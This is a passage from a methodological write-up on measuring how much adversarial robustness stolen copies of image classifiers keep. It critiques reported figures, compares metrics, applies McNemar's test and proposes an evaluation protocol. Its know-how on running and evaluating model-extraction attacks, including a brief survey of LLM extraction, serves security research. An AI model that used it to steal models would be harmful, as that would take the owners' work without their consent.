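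The 28.33% is also the figure given for CW-100, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong column. The paper gives CW-100 and AutoAttack results for 17 models, and the two results are identical for five. Two of the five are victims in the table above, the ResNet-18 with TRADES and the Wide ResNet with STAT-AWP. If AutoAttack really reduced those victims' accuracy more than CW-100 did, as it did for the others, their copies kept a slightly larger share of the victims' robustness than the table shows.

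The BEST rerun on CIFAR-100 has more serious problems. Its clean accuracy is again 28.33%, and it falls to 18.78% under both FGSM and PGD-20 and to 15.08% under PGD-100. In every other row, the extra 80 steps change accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Li and colleagues measured 44.38% clean accuracy in a similar experiment, so the rerun is not a good basis for comparing the two methods on CIFAR-100.

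The main CIFAR-10 figures for DFHL-RS have none of these problems, but the figures for its CIFAR-100 victim do. The victim is listed with 26.84% accuracy under both CW-100 and AutoAttack, while the copy has 20.91% and 19.30%. On the printed figures, the copy kept 72% of its victim's accuracy under AutoAttack, with a gap of 7.5 points. The similar CIFAR-100 victim of Li and colleagues was 2.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under CW-100. If the same is true of the DFHL-RS victim, its true AutoAttack accuracy is about 24.4%, the gap is about 5 points and the copy kept 79%.

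BEST also kept less robustness on CIFAR-100. Its ResNet-18 copy had 13.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 55% of its victim's 24.82%, and kept only 49% of the victim's accuracy under PGD-20. With some victims, the VGG copies made with JBDA again lost about half of their PGD-20 accuracy under AutoAttack, falling from 9.00% to 3.68% in one case. This time BEST was ahead under both attacks, but its lead was 1.9 points under PGD-20 and 6.6 under AutoAttack, so an evaluator relying on PGD would have judged two very different copies to be nearly equal.

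## How should the difference between victim and stolen model be measured and reported?

*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* reports that its CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy under AutoAttack is "only" 8.40 points below the victim's. By the same results, the copy kept 82% of the victim's accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack overturned 49% of the copy's correct answers, against 42% of the victim's. All three measures are accurate, but which of two copies is better can depend on the measure used.

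### Four ways to state the difference

Write $U$ for a model's accuracy on unaltered images and $A$ for its accuracy under direct attack, with $V$ for the victim and $C$ for the copy. Three of the usual measures are

$$\text{gap} = A_V - A_C, \qquad \text{share kept} = \frac{A_C}{A_V}, \qquad \text{survival rate} = \frac{A}{U}.$$

The survival rate is calculated separately for each model. It is the share of the images the model classifies correctly without an attack that it still classifies correctly under attack. The table gives all three measures under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The first four rows are ResNet-18 copies of ResNet-18 victims, and the last is a hypothetical network that gives every image the same label.

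| Copy | Gap | Share kept | Victim's survival rate | Copy's survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFHL-RS, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 points | 82% | 58.0% | 50.7% |
| BEST, CIFAR-10 | 18.7 points | 61% | 57.8% | 41.0% |
| ARD with hard labels, CIFAR-10 | 20.0 points | 58% | 57.8% | 48.3% |
| BEST, CIFAR-100 | 11.1 points | 55% | 43.9% | 31.0% |
| One label for everything, CIFAR-10 | 37.9 points | 21% | 57.8% | 100% |

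The gap between victim and stolen model depends heavily on how robust the victim was. BEST's gap is much smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but only because the CIFAR-100 victim was less robust. The CIFAR-100 copy kept a smaller share of its victim's robustness than the CIFAR-10 copy did.

The share kept corrects for that, but guessing can inflate it. The one-label network keeps 21% of the victim's accuracy under attack, about three times as much as the better of Li and colleagues' hard-label copies made with ordinary images. The ratio also becomes very unstable when the victim's accuracy under attack is close to zero, as it is for an ordinary victim or at a very large ε.

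The survival rate has a worse problem, because each model is scored only on the images it classifies correctly before the attack, and these differ between models. A copy with low clean accuracy is right mostly on easy images, which are more likely to survive an attack. ARD therefore has a higher survival rate than BEST, although BEST is more accurate both with and without the attack. The one-label network gets a perfect score. A fairer version would count only the images that both models classify correctly before the attack, which requires results for each image.

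The fourth measure is agreement on attacked images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_V(x'_i) = f_C(x'_i)].$$

Measuring agreement requires both models to label the same altered picture $x'_i$, which favours the model it was not made on. Agreement also counts shared mistakes as successes. That is fine for someone who wants a faithful imitation, but two models that make the same mistake on every image would score 100% with no robustness.

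Agreement on clean images doesn't reliably predict agreement on attacked ones, because copies reproduce a victim's mistakes much less often than its correct answers. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) measured this for three ordinary CIFAR-10 victims, each copied into its own architecture with 45,000 hard-label queries. The copies matched the victim on 95% to 98% of the images it got right, but on only 21% to 51% of those it got wrong. An ordinary victim makes few mistakes on clean images, so this gap has little effect on overall agreement there. One ResNet-34 and its copy agreed on 93.5% of the test set. If the same two rates held on attacked images, and the victim was right on only 47.91% of them, agreement would be 58%.

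Those rates may not carry over to hardened victims. BEST's main CIFAR-10 copy agreed with its victim on 82.12% of clean test images but was right on only 71.24%, so both models gave the same wrong answer on at least 10.88%. The victim was wrong on 17.08%, so the copy repeated at least 64% of the victim's mistakes, more than any of the three copies of ordinary victims. Perhaps a hardened victim's mistakes follow a more regular pattern, or queries near the decision boundary help the copy learn them.

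It is often more useful to attack each model directly and count the images on which both models withstand the attack, both fail, or only one withstands it. This method doesn't require testing both models on the same altered image, and a good statistical test needs these counts.

### Splitting the 8.40 points

A copy can score lower under attack because it was less accurate before the attack or because the attack overturns more of its correct answers. Since $A$ is the product of clean accuracy and survival rate $S$, the gap splits into

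$$A_V - A_C = \underbrace{(U_V - U_C)\,S_V}_{\text{lower clean accuracy}} + \underbrace{U_C\,(S_V - S_C)}_{\text{greater fragility}}.$$

The DFHL-RS victim's survival rate was 47.91/82.57, or 58.0%. At the same rate, the copy, with 77.86% clean accuracy, would have scored 45.2% under AutoAttack, but it scored 39.51%. Of the victim's 8.4-point lead, 2.7 points are due to the copy's lower clean accuracy and 5.7 to its greater fragility.

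The same calculation for the other attacks shows where the gap changes:

| Attack | Gap | From lower clean accuracy | From greater fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.05 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| PGD-20 | 11.24 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| PGD-100 | 11.05 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| CW-100 | 9.04 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| AutoAttack | 8.40 | 2.7 | 5.7 |

The part of the gap due to lower clean accuracy barely changes between FGSM and AutoAttack, while the part due to fragility falls by about a third. An evaluator who used only FGSM would therefore overestimate how fragile the copy is compared with its victim. BEST's larger gap of 18.7 points consists of 6.7 points from lower clean accuracy and 12.0 from fragility.

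The split depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. Starting from the victim's clean accuracy and the copy's survival rate gives 2.4 and 6.0 points for DFHL-RS instead of 2.7 and 5.7. The formula also assumes that the images the copy misclassifies before any attack would otherwise have survived at the average rate. These images are probably harder than average, and the victim may well misclassify many of them under attack too. If so, the copy's lower clean accuracy accounts for less than 2.7 points of the gap, and its fragility accounts for more of it.

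Reporting results for each image would make this assumption unnecessary. An evaluator could take the images that only the victim classifies correctly under attack and count how many of them the copy misclassified before any attack.

### How much of a difference is chance?

A test set is a sample of the images a model might meet. If a model survives on a share $p$ of $N$ test images, an approximate 95% interval is

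$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

Li and colleagues tested on 5,000 images, so BEST's score of 29.20% has a confidence interval of about ±1.3 points (27.9% to 30.5%). With 1,000 images, a common choice to save compute when running AutoAttack, the interval would be ±2.8 points. These intervals cover only the random variation from sampling the test images. If an attack fails to find some of the model's errors, the score will be too high, and a larger test set does not correct this.

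When two models are tested on the same images, only the images on which their outcomes differ help show which model is more robust. An image of a cat in poor light, for example, may be hard for both. Computing such an interval for each model and checking whether the two overlap wastes information, because it ignores which images the outcomes differ on.

Suppose an evaluator attacks a victim and its copy directly on 1,000 images:

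| | Copy survives | Copy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim survives | 420 | 60 | 480 |
| Victim fails | 25 | 495 | 520 |
| Total | 445 | 555 | 1,000 |

The victim leads by 3.5 points, 48.0% to 44.5%. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval for the lead of −0.9 to 7.9 points, so the models might be equally robust. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the 85 images on which one model survives and the other fails. If the models were equally robust, those images should split about evenly, like 85 tosses of a fair coin. With $b$ = 60 and $c$ = 25, the test statistic is

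$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{35^2}{85} \approx 14.4,$$

far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The paired interval for the lead is

$$\frac{b-c}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}},$$

or about 1.7 to 5.3 points. The formula for $b+c$ below about 25 is less reliable, and an exact coin-toss calculation is better there.

The 18.7-point gap between BEST and its victim hardly needs a significance test, but narrower comparisons do. BEST beat RSLAD, its closest rival with hard labels, by 29.20% to 28.18% under AutoAttack, a lead of 51 images out of 5,000. If the scores are treated as independent, the lead is 1.0 ± 1.8 points. The lead would be significant under McNemar's test if the two copies had different outcomes on fewer than about 677 images, but the published totals don't show how many such images there were.

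A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally robust either, since a small test set can miss a large gap. To support a claim like "as robust as the victim", an evaluator should choose a tolerable gap in advance, perhaps two points, and check that the whole interval lies within it. The interval in the example above extends beyond two points.

### Why one copy is not enough

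McNemar's test compares two particular trained networks. A second extraction with a new random seed would start from different parameters, or at least shuffle the queries differently, and produce another copy that might be more or less robust. Testing the first copy, even on a million images, would not show how much the second would differ in robustness.

*Attackers Can Do Better* has some results that seem to show this kind of variation. When its copier trained ResNet-18 copies of a pre-trained ResNet-34 on artificial images, clean accuracy was 71.97% with 5,000 queries, 70.46% with 10,000 and 69.01% with 20,000. More queries should not make a copy worse. The test set had 10,000 images, so each figure has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, and the drop of almost three points is too large to come from the choice of test images. It may be due to variation between training runs or to something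 about the artificial images, but we can't tell which from one figure per setting.

Oliynyk and colleagues also suggest that randomness in training mostly affects how a copy learns the victim's mistakes. If that is right, copies of the same victim may differ more under attack than on clean images, because the victim makes many more mistakes under attack.

With $R$ copies, the interval for their average accuracy under attack is

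$$\bar{A} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between copies and $t$ allows for having estimated it from few of them. Five copies scoring 38.0%, 39.0%, 39.5%, 40.0% and 41.0% have an average of 39.5% with an interval of ±1.4 points. Three copies with the same standard deviation would give ±2.8, so the last two runs halve the uncertainty.

Neither of the main robustness-copying papers gives such an interval for its headline results. Computing time is a weak reason to omit it for ResNet-18 copies made with 5,000 images. At the speed Li and colleagues reported, BEST's 200 passes take just over an hour on one graphics card, so five copies take less than six hours.

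The spread across stolen copies matters as well as the average, because a thief can make five copies and keep the best. Repeated copies of one victim support a conclusion about that victim only, so a claim about hardened victims in general requires testing several of them.

### The choice of checkpoint

Every extraction run produces a series of copies, one after each pass through the queries, and somebody has to pick one. For the two that Li and colleagues reported, these are the hard-label results under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 copies on CIFAR-10:

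| Method | Best copy under PGD-20 | Final copy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBDA | 15.42% | 12.08% | 3.34 |
| ARD | 27.94% | 18.38% | 9.56 |
| IAD | 28.08% | 19.34% | 8.74 |
| RSLAD | 28.18% | 21.08% | 7.10 |
| BEST | 29.20% | 29.12% | 0.08 |

BEST leads ARD by 1.3 points at the best checkpoint and by 10.7 at the last, so reporting only one of these figures would be misleading. The best checkpoint shows how robust a copy the method can produce, while the last shows how robust a copy the thief gets without knowing when to stop training.

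Li and colleagues blame the drop on robust overfitting, in which a network keeps improving on its altered training images while losing robustness on new ones. They attribute BEST's stability to its uncertain examples, but randomly cropping, flipping, rotating and adding noise to the images also helps. Without these changes, the robust accuracy of BEST's copy fell from a peak of 21.02% to 18.46% at the end of training. Its clean accuracy rose from 65.54% to 70.30% over the same period, so a thief monitoring only clean accuracy would have kept training.

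The choice of checkpoint also changes the number of queries. The most robust copies needed about 100 passes through the 5,000 pictures, or half a million queries, while the final copies used the full million. When Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate earlier and stopped at 400,000 queries, BEST scored 26.40% under AutoAttack, 2.8 points below its highest score.

Picking the best checkpoint by its score on the test images biases the result upwards, because the highest score tends to be partly luck. If ten checkpoints all had a true robustness of about 30% and their scores had independent random errors, the highest score on 5,000 images would be about one percentage point too high on average. The bias is usually smaller in practice, because checkpoints from one run mostly fail on the same images. It grows with the number of candidates and is largest for methods whose robustness fluctuates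 most during training. Selecting by PGD-20 and then reporting AutoAttack does not remove the bias, since both scores depend on the same images.

Li and colleagues seem to have used the same 5,000 images for selection and reporting, though their paper doesn't say so outright. The resulting bias can't explain ARD's drop of nearly ten points, but it could affect the one-point differences in the first column.

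Choosing on one set of images and reporting on another avoids this problem. A thief could do the same by holding back a few hundred queries and attacking the copy on them, using the victim's labels. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the copier made every choice on 5,000 validation images, and the CIFAR-10 test set was used only for the final evaluation.

Such a validation set is good for ranking checkpoints but not for estimating how good the copy is. One of those copies, made with artificial images, had 93.34% accuracy on the copier's artificial validation images but 78.88% on the real test set. Another, made with photographs harder than CIFAR-10's, had 67.24% on the validation images and 87.59% on the test set.

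### What the published guidelines ask for

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers and recommends how to evaluate extraction attacks. Evaluators should always report the copy's accuracy, its agreement with the victim, and the victim's accuracy together. They should also state what data the copier had, what kind of answers the victim returned, how many queries the copier made, and whether either model started from pre-trained parameters. They should keep standard test sets whole, because using part of one for queries makes small differences between papers hard to interpret.

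Pre-training made BEST's copy much more robust, but only 18 of the 47 papers reported how the copy's parameters were initialized, and only 7 reported this for the victim. The guidelines advise comparing extraction methods only when the copiers had the same knowledge. By that standard, BEST and DFHL-RS don't belong in one ranking, since BEST had CIFAR-10 images and DFHL-RS had no real images.

The copy's own accuracy under attack is not among the recommended measures. The third measure, beside accuracy and agreement, is transferability, or how often adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the victim, which matters to a scout rather than a thief. (The printed formula compares the victim's label for an altered picture with itself, where it clearly should compare it with the label for the original.)

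Even transferability was measured too inconsistently to compare. Twelve of the papers measured it, mostly with FGSM or PGD, at perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 0.9. Oliynyk and colleagues include Khaled and colleagues' comparison among them, with ε values of 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. But those are the sizes used to train the hardened victims, and the tests were meant to measure the copies' own robustness. Papers need to state much more clearly which model supplied the gradients, since even specialists can classify a robustness test as a transferability test.

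Under the guidelines, evaluators of transferability should borrow strong attacks and known warning signs from research on adversarial examples. The same advice would work just as well for testing the stolen model itself.

*Attackers Can Do Better* left transferability out of its comparison with earlier work for the same reason, and didn't measure the copies' robustness. It ran one transfer test with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class border. Between 0% and 16% of the examples fooled the victim. An example that only just crosses the copy's border will often fall short of the victim's, so the low rates may be due more to the attack than to the copies.

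Work on language models has not filled the gap. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of copying a language model from its text answers. It measures the copy's accuracy on six sets of test questions, the similarity of its answers to the victim's, and how much it repeats itself, but it doesn't test the copy on adversarial inputs. Its section on "adaptive robustness" is instead about whether marks that the owner hides in the victim's answers can still be detected in a copy after the copier paraphrases those answers.

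Their results do support measuring each property separately. With 1,000 queries, the Model Leeching method had an average accuracy of 61.05%, within 0.1 points of the best, but the lowest similarity to the victim, at 0.073. The QEDKS method had the highest similarity, at 0.349, with 59.10% accuracy. If accuracy and similarity don't predict each other, there is little reason to expect either to predict robustness.

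### A protocol

The steps below are for small colour images and L-infinity changes, but only the numbers would need to change for other data.

1. **Write down the claim first.** "The copy is within two points of its victim at ε = 8/255" is testable. Fix the norm, the main ε and the tolerable gap before running any attack.

2. **Describe what the copier had.** List the query images, the kind of labels, the number of queries, the architectures and any pre-training.

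3. **Keep three sets of images apart.** Use one for queries, one for choosing checkpoints and settings, and the full standard test set for the final results.

4. **Train two victims.** They should share an architecture and training images, but only one should have adversarial training. Run AutoAttack on the hardened one before copying it, because matching a weak victim proves nothing.

5. **Make at least five copies of each victim.** Change only the random seed between copies of the same victim. If copies of the ordinary victim look as robust as copies of the hardened one, the robustness comes from the extraction procedure or from a failed attack, and not from the victim's answers.

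6. **Train an independent robust model.** Give it the copy's architecture and the copier's images with their true labels, and train it adversarially without the victim's answers. If it does as well as the copies, stealing the victim gained the thief no robustness. It also provides the third model for transfer tests.

7. **Use one checkpoint rule for every copy.** Select by accuracy under attack on the second set of images, and report the final checkpoint as well.

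8. **Attack each model directly, with the same ε and settings.** AutoAttack plus PGD-100 with the cross-entropy and CW losses is a reasonable minimum. If doubling the number of steps still lowers any model's accuracy, use the larger number on all of them.

9. **Take the worst case for each image, at several values of ε.** Sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12/255 give a usable curve. Check the separate attacks for warning signs before combining them.

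10. **Fill in the transfer grid separately.** Label every result with the model that supplied the gradients. If a transferred example fools a model that survived the direct attacks at the same ε, count that image as an error in the worst case too.

11. **Report the gap with its uncertainty.** Give clean accuracy and worst-case accuracy for both models, the gap in points with a paired interval for each copy, and the share kept. Then give the average and spread over the copies, and split the gap into lower clean accuracy and greater fragility.

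12. **Publish the outcome for every image.** A file with one row per test image and one column per model, attack and ε is small even for 10,000 images. With it, anyone can run McNemar's test, recompute the worst case, or add a stronger attack later without retraining a single model.
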